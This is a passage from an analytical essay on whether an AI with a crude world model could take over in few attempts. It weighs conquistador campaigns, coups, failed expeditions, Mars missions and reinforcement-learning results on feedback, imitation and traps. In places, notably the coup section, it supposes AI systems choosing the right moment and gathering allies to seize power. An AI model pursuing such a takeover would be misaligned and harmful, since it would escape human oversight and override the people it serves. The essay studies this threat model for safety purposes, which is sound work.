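The evidence supports a middle position between the two hypotheses. People generally understood part of what they were doing, and that understanding guided what they tried. Most of the rest of their success came from copying and repeated trials. Human dominance is therefore poor evidence that an agent with a crude world model could take over in a few attempts, because humans never had to succeed in so few.

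A learner with few tries would have to reason better to be as likely to succeed as one with many. If each try has an independent chance of success, a learner with 25 tries needs only about a 9% chance on each to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, while a learner with two tries needs about 68% on each.

Better reasoning could raise the odds that much on some problems. Anyone who knew the physics of the wheel could have built a nearly perfect one within a try or two. The six students who inherited a theory covering both effects mostly built the right kind of wheel, compact and uneven, but six people are too few to show how much the theory helped. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that much of culture worked without anyone understanding it, but that science needs at least some people who deeply understand what they are doing. The commenter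 suspects that human writing would become far more useful to an AI once its understanding passed some threshold.

However, good reasoning from the wrong evidence would not help much. In the manioc example, a clever newcomer could skip the steps that looked pointless, which were the ones that prevented slow poisoning. Like the students with partial theories, an AI that understood only some of the causes of human behaviour might confidently stop looking for the others, and with few attempts it would have little chance to discover its mistake.

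A different experiment could change this assessment. The wheel experiments gave everyone five tries, and a bad wheel used up only one. Researchers could vary the number of tries and the accuracy of people's theories separately, using a problem with many interacting parts in which a bad enough failure ended the chain. If people with accurate but incomplete theories and only two tries did as well as long chains of people without theories, it would be much more plausible that an AI could replace trials with understanding. If they did badly, it would suggest that people learn something from trials that even good theories leave out.

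If archaeologists found complicated tools that appeared suddenly, with no cruder versions before them in the region or nearby, that would suggest individuals had worked them out. A long series of small changes would fit copying better, although people who understood their tools could have made small changes too.

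## What people achieved with few attempts

Some people have conquered countries, seized governments or landed machines on Mars in only one or two attempts, although humanity as a whole has had an enormous number. If they managed this with a crude understanding of what they faced, an AI might not need many attempts either.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Some people think an AI that started out in a laboratory would need almost magical technology to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, answers them with three conquerors from the early 1500s:

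- Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 508 soldiers and 16 horses, by HistoryNet's count. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later.
- Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. A textbook from Macmillan puts the population of the empire at more than nine million.
- Afonso de Albuquerque captured several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

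Their early guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Kokotajlo thinks they succeeded because conquest is largely a matter of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can start small, since each victory brings allies for the next battle and people tend to join the side they expect others to join.

If every victory doubles a conqueror's force, seven victories turn 500 men into 64,000. With a 90% chance of winning each time, he has a 48% chance of winning all seven, and with an 80% chance he has 21%. If he survives half of his defeats and can try again after each of those, the 21% rises to 44%.

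Cortés survived a heavy defeat in the summer of 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan and killed several hundred Spaniards and many more of their allies. He retreated to the allied state of Tlaxcala and spent months preparing to return. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510, lost it within months and retook it before the end of the year. In 1513 he failed to take Aden.

At Kokotajlo's talk, a questioner suggested that steel armour had let the Spaniards hurt the Aztecs without being hurt. Kokotajlo replied that many of the Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was almost as good, and that the Aztecs came close to wiping them out several times. So each of these conquests was a short series of attempts, and any defeat might have ended it.

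### What the conquerors knew beforehand

Both Cortés and Pizarro were ignorant of a great deal when they set out, but neither was a beginner.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown at the start | The size of the empire, its politics, its main language and how its armies fought | How strong the Inca armies were and how the emperor would receive him |
| Practised earlier | Spanish campaigns in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, including the conquest of Cuba, in which he took part | Decades in the Americas and two earlier expeditions down the coast |
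| Allies | Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and elsewhere | Peoples the Incas had conquered, and Atahualpa's enemies in a civil war |
| Disease | Smallpox, from 1520 | An epidemic that probably killed the previous emperor and so led to the civil war |

Two other Spanish captains had explored the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518. Maya fighters killed dozens of men on the first voyage, and its captain died of his wounds. The second captain returned with news of a rich state inland. Cortés could therefore learn from a failure he had not suffered himself.

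Cortés also found people who could tell him what he didn't know. One was a shipwrecked Spaniard who had lived among the Maya for years and spoke their language. Another was Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Until she learned Spanish, Cortés needed both of them to negotiate with the Aztecs.

Pizarro's first two expeditions failed. The first, in 1524, turned back after hunger and fighting. On the second, he reached the Inca port of Tumbes, saw signs of great wealth and took home local boys who learned Spanish and later interpreted for him. By the time he attacked, he also had the example of Cortés, who had taken the Aztec emperor Moctezuma captive.

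Kokotajlo suggests that the Spaniards had an advantage because they had met more foreign cultures than the Incas had. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, likewise regards the early Spanish campaigns in the Atlantic islands as important models for the later ones. The conquerors had a crude understanding of Mexico and Peru but a fairly good understanding of how to carry out a conquest, much of it learned from other people's attempts.

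### How much of the conquest was Spanish

The armies that defeated the Aztec empire were alliances of many peoples with their own reasons to fight. Dyck, who reviews eight recent books on the conquest, therefore calls it misleading to ask how a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire, and many historians agree. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, argues that the Spanish invasion could not have brought down the empire without native help. The people of Tlaxcala provided experienced warriors, food, knowledge of the country and a place to retreat to. According to Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

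Kokotajlo estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Cortés never commanded more than about 1,300 Spaniards, so if they were the other 2%, the whole army had at most about 65,000 men.

Another HistoryNet article argues that scholars have underrated Cortés as a general by giving the credit to weapons, smallpox and allies. He had to win his allies over, and the Tlaxcaltecs fought him before they joined him. But they had resisted the Aztecs for decades and had good reasons of their own to want the alliance. Restall now thinks that even the phrase "native allies" gives the Spaniards too much credit, because local leaders often formed the alliances themselves.

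Disease also helped Cortés. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments* judges that military advantages were not enough to explain his victory and that European viruses were at least as important. National Geographic's *Guns, germs, and horses brought Cortés victory over the mighty Aztec empire* (2016) credits smallpox with preventing the Aztecs from finishing off the defeated Spaniards in 1520. This is doubtful for the first days of the retreat, since the epidemic seems to have reached the capital only in the autumn. But it struck well before the final siege, and EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* lists the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, among the dead. Disease gave Albuquerque no comparable help, so it cannot explain all three conquests.

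These objections damage Kokotajlo's argument less than they might seem to, because gaining allies is the main part of his model. But they change what the conquests are evidence of. A small group with a crude model ended up in control after a war that other people mostly fought, and only because its opponents were already divided and its allies misjudged what they would get. Carballo explains that in central Mexico, a state that won a war usually taxed the losers and left them to govern themselves. The Tlaxcaltecs probably expected something similar, but Spain intended to rule directly. The Tlaxcaltecs' model of the Spaniards was also crude, and they had less chance to correct it afterwards.

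Spanish control was also far from complete when Tenochtitlan fell. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala fought beside the Spaniards, then rebelled against them twice. A takeover must be hard to reverse, and conquests like these took a few years to begin but much longer to reach that point.

### Well-equipped expeditions that failed

Henrich and his colleagues use failed expeditions to show how little intelligence and equipment can do without local knowledge. Sir John Franklin sailed for the Canadian Arctic in 1845 with two steam-driven ships. *Last Words Missing* (Roberts, 2012) calls his expedition the strongest that anyone had sent there. Ice trapped the ships for two winters. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, according to the anthropologist Robert Boyd in *Culture*. Inuit had raised families in the same region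 for at least 700 years. In a Maclean's interview, *Humans’ capacity for culture is the key to our success*, Henrich says that the Inuit name for the main harbour on King William Island, near where the ships got stuck, means "lots of fat".

Franklin's men met people who could have helped them. Carleton College's *Searches & Final Moments* retells Inuit reports of about 40 men dragging sledges south, who bought some seal meat and moved on. They did not learn to hunt seals, though this might not have been enough to save them, because Inuit lived in small groups and the island may not have been able to feed 100 men in one place. Roald Amundsen came to the same island in 1903 with a crew of six. He spent two winters there, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and then became the first person to sail through the Northwest Passage.

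In 1860 Robert Burke set out to cross Australia from south to north. Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe how he left his base camp at Cooper's Creek with three companions, five camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks. After eight weeks they reached the tidal swamps of the north coast, but after ten they were short of food and started eating their animals. One man died on the way back. The other three reached the camp a few hours after the men there had given up waiting. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local people ate, but didn't prepare it in the way that removes its harmful effects. Burke and his deputy, William Wills, died. John King survived because Aboriginal people took him in.

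*The cultural evolution of technology* treats disasters like these as an experiment that stranded explorers have repeated many times. The explorers had weeks or years to learn and nobody opposing them, but they could try only a few foods or methods before they became too weak to go on, and a bad method might seem to work at first.

Spanish conquerors often failed too, including some who were very well prepared. According to American Heritage, Hernando de Soto had served with Pizarro in Peru and come home rich. In 1539 he took about 600 men to Florida, a force that History News Network describes as the largest and best-equipped army yet raised for the New World. He seized local rulers to make their people obey him, a method that had worked in Peru. But no single ruler controlled much of the south-east, so a captured chief gave him only porters and food for a few days. He died beside the Mississippi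 in 1542.

Pánfilo de Narváez did worse in 1528, when he was aiming for a river on the western side of the Gulf of Mexico. According to The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World*, his pilot landed him in Florida and thought he had missed the river by 45 miles at most, when it was 1,500 miles away by land. Narváez marched inland with 300 men while his ships went to find the river. The crews searched for a year and never saw the men again. Only four of the 300 reached Mexico.

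Before 1565, at least nine Spanish attempts to explore, convert or settle Florida and the neighbouring coast failed. A table from Macmillan includes the attempts by Juan Ponce de León, whom Calusa fighters killed in 1521, and Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, whose settlement collapsed in 1526 through sickness and attacks. *The Western Invasion* adds a mission in 1549, a colony that lost its fleet in a hurricane, and three further efforts between 1560 and 1563. The Spanish founded St Augustine in 1565 and held it. Spain had made about ten attempts by then, although most of the leaders had only one each.

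### Coups

Conquests are hard to count, but political scientists have counted coups. Powell and Thyne (2011) listed them in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and still update the list. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

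About half of coup attempts succeed. The 2015 release of the *Powell-Thyne coup data* lists 236 successes and 238 failures, and *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* gives a later total of 491 attempts, about half of them successful. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger that day and warned that larger updates in the following weeks would bring substantial revisions.

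Plotters choose when to act, which helps explain how coups can have a success rate as high as 50% despite the danger. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that failure can mean prison, exile or death, so nobody would stage a coup without some assurance of success. The 491 attempts come from more than 12,000 country-years, or about one attempt per country every 25 years. Suppose that ten out of 100 plots have a 50% chance of success and the other 90 have a 5% chance. If only the ten best go ahead, about half of the recorded attempts should succeed, compared with fewer than a tenth if all 100 go ahead.

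"Assurance" is too strong a word, though. Most plotters knew the army and the government from the inside and were risking their lives, yet half of them still failed. Some may have knowingly accepted even odds or worse, perhaps because they expected to be arrested anyway. Others must have misjudged their chances.

Powell and Thyne count only overt coup attempts, so their list leaves out plots that the police discovered early or that the plotters dropped. A dataset from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois has a category for conspiracies, but nobody can count the plots that stayed secret. If there was one secret plot for every recorded attempt, only a quarter of all plots succeeded.

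Failed plotters rarely get another chance. If 90% of failures rule out another attempt, a plotter with a 50% chance of success per attempt has only about a 53% chance of eventually succeeding. Coups are therefore good evidence that people can succeed without practising the complete attempt. They are weaker evidence that people can succeed with crude models, because plotters usually know the people they need to win over. Many could also study earlier attempts in their own country. Bolivia, for example, had 23 between 1950 and 2015. A successful coup also gains less than an AI takeover would. A new president takes over a state whose officials already obey whoever is in charge, and somebody else may remove him days or years later.

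An AI could likewise wait for a good moment, if it had the time. AIs that were good at judging their chances might succeed in most of their attempts, even if takeover was nearly always impossible.

### First attempts in space

Space missions show how much strong theory and careful testing can achieve on a first attempt when nobody is trying to stop it. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.

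The engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry, had experience from earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber. But they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. Yudkowsky accepts that this knowledge is why the mission almost worked, but he argues that getting a new project to work completely is much harder, even for very careful people.

His other example, Viking 1, is less discouraging than he makes it sound. Viking 1 and its twin were NASA's first attempts to land on Mars, and both landed safely, though landing was supposedly the one-shot part. The faulty software update that ended Viking 1's mission was a routine correction, sent after the lander had spent six years on the surface instead of the planned 90 days.

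New rockets have a mixed record on their first flights. The Saturn V succeeded in 1967, and the Space Shuttle succeeded in 1981 with two astronauts on board. The first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because its guidance software, which had worked many times on the Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's greater horizontal speed. SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008, by which time the company had almost run out of money. These flights are famous, so they don't show how often new rockets succeed in general. That rate would also depend on how different a rocket has to be from the previous model to count as new.

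### What the successes had in common

| Case | Prior practice | Local information | Room for correction | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | Mostly other people's campaigns | Good, through interpreters and allies | Survived one heavy defeat | Strong but divided, and weakened by disease |
| Pizarro | Two failed expeditions of his own | Some, from scouting and interpreters | Could go home twice, but not once he had met the emperor | Strong but divided by civil war |
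| De Soto | Conquest of Peru | Some, from an interpreter and captive guides | Three years, without resupply | Many separate peoples |
| Franklin | Earlier Arctic voyages | Little | Little once the ice closed in | None |
| Burke and Wills | Little | Little | Little | None |
| Coup plotters | Often earlier coups in the same country | Good, as insiders | A few hours or days | Divided, and able to change sides |
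| Mars probes | Earlier probes and tests on the ground | Good theory, few measurements | Only by radio | None |

Help from local people distinguishes the successes from the failures better than equipment does. Franklin and de Soto failed despite having some of the best equipment available. Cortés got food, directions and translations from people who had spent their lives in Mexico, and Amundsen later got similar help from Inuit in the Arctic. Both men made few attempts themselves but used what others had learned from a great many, much as the members of any society draw on its cumulative culture.

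Practice helped when the new task was close to the old one. It may have hurt de Soto, who went looking for another empire as rich as Peru's. The Mars probes relied on by far the best theory, but could still fail because of one valve. NASA did have an advantage over France before 1940, because Mars did not change in response to NASA's plans, while Germany's army changed in response to France's defences.

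None of the successful cases combined poor local information, no relevant practice and strong, united opposition. An AI might have good information about people, and people are often divided, but its opponents would know about cases like that of Cortés. Seven cases, remembered for their drama, are too few to show how much each factor matters.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging the odds of something from only the cases that turned out well enough to attract attention. If 300 adventurers each have a 1% chance of conquering an empire, three will succeed on average. If ten adventurers each have a 30% chance, the average is also three. Someone who reads about three conquerors cannot tell which odds they faced without also knowing how many adventurers failed.

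Kokotajlo already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others like them, and then found Albuquerque after 20 minutes of searching online. Three such conquests by two neighbouring kingdoms within about 30 years are unlikely to be pure luck. But the prediction was easy to confirm, because a search for successful conquerors would find some even if most attempts failed. Other writers have added the Normans in England, the Bolsheviks in 1917 and the East India Company, but the longer list is still biased towards successes.

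Asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. He added that there were no other empires there as large as the Aztec and Inca ones. This is a reasonable reply, since the Spaniards did defeat both of the large empires they found. However, de Soto and Narváez also hoped to find one, and they could not have known beforehand that they wouldn't. Other expeditions failed because of rivals. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado lost many of his people to cold in the Andes in 1534, then discovered that another Spaniard had already founded a town at his destination.

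The stories about lost explorers have the opposite bias. Henrich told Maclean's that he has "a library of these things", and he collected them because they ended badly. They show that clever people can die for lack of local knowledge, but not how often this happens.

Biased examples can still prove that something is possible. One conquest by a small force is enough to refute the claim that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined. It takes a fair sample to say anything about the odds, and a fair sample of conquests would need:

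- a list of attempts that someone drew up without knowing how they ended, including expeditions that turned back
- a definition of success fixed in advance, such as holding the territory for 20 years
- a record of each leader's experience, information and allies at the start, and of any epidemic
- a note of which attempts learned from earlier ones, since those are not independent

The Spanish crown's contracts with expedition leaders would be a good starting point for a list of attempts, because both sides signed them before anyone knew the result. The list would include Narváez and de Soto as well as Pizarro. But it would leave out Cortés, who had only a governor's permission to explore and trade, and conquered Mexico after the governor had tried to stop him.

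## How feedback corrects a crude model

Cortés began with a crude picture of Mexico and had time to correct it, but Burke and Wills died before they could correct their picture of the Australian interior. The harm a bad model does depends partly on how soon its user sees the results of acting on it. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, makes this precise.

An agent works in an open loop if it sets a plan in advance and carries it out without adjusting it in response to results. It works in a closed loop if it observes the result of each action and adjusts the next. A darts player can't correct a throw once the dart has left his hand, but a driver keeps correcting the steering.

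### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to close a gap of 100 between how things are and how it wants them to be. It plans an action to close the whole gap, but its actions have only 70% of the effect it expects, so the first one leaves a gap of 30. If it then measures the gap after each action and plans again with the same wrong model, the next four actions shrink the gap to 9, 2.7, 0.81 and 0.24. The agent never discovers that its actions are weak, but it succeeds because each new plan starts from the real gap rather than the one it predicted.

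Let k be the true effect of an action divided by the expected effect, and let e(t) be the gap at step t. Each action removes k times the current gap, so

e(t+1) = (1 − k)e(t)

The gap shrinks whenever 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means that k must lie between 0 and 2.

| True effect ÷ expected effect | Gap after each of five actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90, 81, 73, 66, 59 | Closes slowly |
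| 0.7 | 30, 9, 2.7, 0.81, 0.24 | Closes quickly |
| 1.5 | −50, 25, −12.5, 6.3, −3.1 | Overshoots, then closes |
| 2.2 | −120, 144, −173, 207, −249 | Grows |
| −0.2 | 120, 144, 173, 207, 249 | Grows, because the agent has the direction wrong |

The model can therefore be very crude, as long as it gets the direction right and the true effect is less than twice the expected one. An agent that overestimates its effect still succeeds but needs more actions. It takes 22 actions to cut the gap to a tenth when k is 0.1, compared with two when k is 0.7. An agent that might be underestimating its effect can make only half of each correction it plans, which works as long as the true effect is less than four times what it expects.

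### Delay and the point of no return

The example assumes that the agent sees each result at once. Suppose instead that it sees the gap one step late, so that each correction responds to the gap as it was one step earlier:

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.7e(t−1)

If the first two gaps are both 100, the next eight are 30, −40, −61, −33, 10, 33, 26 and 3. The agent keeps pushing to close a gap that it has already closed, then makes the same mistake in the other direction. The swings get smaller, so it eventually reaches its target. But if −50 is a point of no return, the process ends at −61. Without the delay, the gap would never have fallen below zero.

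Delay also reduces the error that the loop can tolerate. Trying e(t) = z^t as a solution, with k in place of 0.7, gives

z² − z + k = 0

The two solutions for z multiply to k. When k is more than a quarter, they are a pair of complex numbers of size √k, so the swings die away only if k is less than 1. The limit on k has fallen from 2 to 1, so the swings no longer die away if the agent underestimates its effect at all.

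Smaller corrections help here too. If the agent makes only half of each correction, the gap runs 65, 30, 7, −3 and −6 before it returns towards zero, and never comes near −50. The agent can also allow for the delay by remembering its last action and subtracting that action's expected effect before planning the next. The gap then runs 30, 30, 9, 9, 2.7 and 2.7, with no overshoot, and the limit on k goes back up to 2. The agent is still wrong about the strength of its actions, but this does little harm once it knows about the delay. Feedback can correct a mistake about strength as the agent goes along, but a mistake about timing can take the agent past the point of no return before it has seen the evidence.

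### Long plans in a wrong model

Most tasks involve more than closing one gap. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, usually describe a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the error in an agent's forecast of its total reward when its estimates of these probabilities are slightly wrong.

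Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh and improve it. The agent follows the same rule for choosing actions in the real task and in its model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step further into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place at any step. If the model has the rewards right, the original lemma limits the error in the forecast to

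γε / (1 − γ)²

So the possible error grows with the square of the number of steps that matter. Lobel and Parr noticed that this counts some of the misplaced probability more than once. The exact limit is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

If γ is 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead and can earn at most 100. The limits are then:

| Probability misplaced per step | Original limit on the error | Exact limit |
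|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 50 |
| 5% | 495 | 83 |

An agent that chooses the best plan according to its model may lose up to twice the limit compared with the best real plan. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the agent could lose nearly everything. The loss reaches the exact limit when a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever in one version of the world, while in the other each step carries a small chance of falling into a state that gives no reward forever. A small error in the model can therefore do the most harm when it concerns such a trap.

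*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that some researchers let a program simulate only short stretches, for example fewer than ten steps, because error grows with the square of the horizon. Short simulations keep the program's forecasts close to states it has observed.

These are worst cases, and they can make a crude model look more dangerous than it is. In the worked example, the model predicts a gap of 0 when the true result is 30, so it assigns all its probability to the wrong outcome at every step. The agent still nearly closes the gap, but the lemma guarantees almost nothing about such a model because it treats small and large errors the same. We can use the lemma to judge when to trust a long forecast, but not when feedback will make up for a bad one.

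A model can also go wrong because of where its data came from. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a model of helicopter dynamics fitted to data from an expert's flights. A controller using this model soon flies the helicopter into situations the expert never entered, where the model is inaccurate. If the model makes an unfamiliar situation look better than it is, the controller will even steer toward it.

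Their remedy is to fly with the current controller, add the new data to the old, fit the model again and repeat. Here feedback changes the model, whereas in the worked example it changed only the actions. Ross and Bagnell prove that this can work even if none of the models available to the learner is correct, as long as one of them predicts the collected data well and some of the data comes from situations a good controller would enter. They tested the method on simulated helicopter aerobatics, where the learner could start every flight afresh.

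### Copying an expert, with and without correction

An agent can skip the model and simply copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can go badly wrong on long tasks. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and the task has T steps. A mistake may take the learner somewhere the expert never went, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. A mistake at step t can therefore cost up to about T − t further steps. Adding these up gives roughly εT²/2, and the limit that Ross and colleagues state is

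T²ε

Now suppose that the learner has trained in the situations its own mistakes create, and that the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u. The limit becomes

uTε

If the error rate is one in 10,000 and u is 5, the limits are 1 and 0.05 for a task of 100 steps. For a task of 1,000 steps, they are 100 and 0.5.

The problem appears even in very simple tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the program has a 1% error rate and always sees the correct previous item, it makes one mistake in 100 items on average. If it has to use its own previous answer instead, it makes about 29 mistakes, according to their formula.

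To get the better limit, Ross and colleagues developed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner attempts the task, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. DAgger worked well on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. But all this correction happens in training. The learner needs an expert and many attempts, and the number of rounds grows with the length of the task. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T, and the two limits are the same.

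The contrast between square and linear growth turned out to be less general than it looked. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that a learner can get linear growth from recordings alone, with no interaction, under four conditions:

- the expert always does the same thing in the same situation
- the learner uses shared parameters for all the steps, so that what it learns about one step helps with the others
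- the rules the learner can represent include the expert's
- training penalizes the learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's real choice (the logarithmic loss), and not just for being wrong

The proof by Foster and colleagues compares whole attempts instead of single steps. In each attempt, the learner either matches the expert throughout or departs from it somewhere. With enough recordings, the chance of a departure becomes small however long the task is. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these conditions no interactive method can do better in general. The shortfall still grows with the square of the task's length if every step needs its own rule, in which case interaction can help, or if the expert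 acts partly at random.

The third condition matters most for crude models, which may be unable to represent the expert's rule at all. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case for next-token prediction, the standard way to train language models. They prove that the learner falls further short of the best rule it could have represented as sequences get longer. A different kind of training could in principle avoid this.

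Physical control can be harder still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions can take any value on a scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the errors of simple learned rules can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out such growth. An error that doubles at every step, as it might for someone balancing a pole, grows from 0.001 to more than 1 in ten steps. Someone who watches the pole can correct the error while it is small.

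Copying an expert without feedback can work on long tasks if the learner can represent what the expert does and has enough examples. Feedback matters most when the learner's model is wrong in a way that more examples won't fix, or when small errors grow on their own.

### How much of a world model a general agent needs

The agent in the worked example knew only which way to push and roughly how hard. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents could achieve all intelligent behaviour in a similar way, by reacting to the world without an internal model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents that pursue a wide range of long-term goals must have such a model.

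As Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out, researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for anything from a predictor to a learned simulator. Richens and colleagues mean the probability of each possible next state after each action. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Someone who knows how this agent would act for each goal can then work out any transition probability P with an error of at most

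√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with a true probability of 50%, the error is at most 10 percentage points if the agent is perfect at goals with 51 sub-goals, and at most 14 points if it is only half as successful as it could be at those goals. If the agent is perfect at goals with 5,001 sub-goals, the error is at most 1 point.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. Its choice indicates which one is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices allow a close estimate of the probability. Richens and colleagues tried a version of this in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents that could handle longer goals yielded more accurate models, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

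An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can do without a model. It can behave perfectly even if no one can recover the probabilities from its behaviour. This is consistent with the worked example, where the agent never looked more than one step ahead.

The theorem assumes that the number of states is finite, the agent can see which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out traps, which are states the agent can't leave. An agent that may fall into a trap cannot pursue a long goal that keeps returning to the same state. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that cannot see everything.

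Even without traps, the theorem allows large gaps in what an agent knows about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1% and the agent is perfect at goals with 51 sub-goals, its estimate of that probability can still be off by as much as 0.6 percentage points, six times the probability itself. A very capable agent could therefore mistake a rare outcome for an impossible one, or think it several times more likely than it is.

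Richens and colleagues add that an agent would need an accurate model if it had to perform well on such tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure could kill it. This supports the idea that a crude model is a serious handicap when there is only one try. But the theorem is about success across many goals. Someone with only one goal may need to know very little, as with the ball and the ramp, where a measured speed was enough. Richens and colleagues also accept that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, an agent will have to learn as it acts, and only as fast as it can interact with the world.

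### Traps and safe exploration

Feedback helps only an agent that can still use it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the simplest case where it can't help. An agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In a second possible world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. No learning method can guarantee good results in both worlds, because the agent has to choose before it has any evidence, and a wrong choice is permanent. Only what the agent knew beforehand can reduce the risk. An agent with no idea which world it is in has a 50% chance of ruin, and one that is already 99% sure has a 1% chance.

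Many theoretical results avoid the problem by assuming that traps do not exist or that the agent can start again. Kosoy points out that neither assumption is acceptable for a surgeon or someone in charge of a spacecraft, unless they can train in a good enough simulator.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more surprising result about agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could in principle simulate. Acting optimally here means only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from its current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap where nothing it does makes any difference still counts as optimal.

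Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that no course of action leads to almost perfect rewards forever. In that case, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. These events include the agent's own destruction. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to act before it became unable to destroy itself.

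The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions n times and then gives it up for good.
2. There is a possible environment that has looked exactly the same so far, but in which one more try would bring perfect rewards forever.
3. The agent has to end up acting optimally there too, so it can't give up. It must keep trying everything.
4. If one of the things it tries has at least a probability ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which falls towards zero.

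One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out. An agent that had to be optimal in every environment would eventually jump to find out.

Cohen and colleagues accept the obvious objection that nobody needs such an agent, and they contrast it with a Bayesian agent, which explores only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance to that moment never coming. Trying the second action at the start is worth the risk because it raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about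 1 in 103, and the agent does best never to try it again.

This seems sensible, although an agent that gives up too soon will never learn the truth. The theorem therefore leaves room for learning that isn't fatal, but it shows that an agent has to leave some things untried to stay safe, and that it needs prior knowledge to decide which.

That knowledge can come from an adviser. In Kosoy's method, an agent acts when it is confident that an action is safe, and otherwise lets the adviser act and watches. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have some chance of choosing the best action, but it doesn't have to be good at the task overall. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's limit on its average loss per step falls to a tenth, while the limit on how many times it needs help grows only about tenfold. The proof covers only a finite number of states and possible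 worlds, and the guarantee weakens as the number of possible worlds grows.

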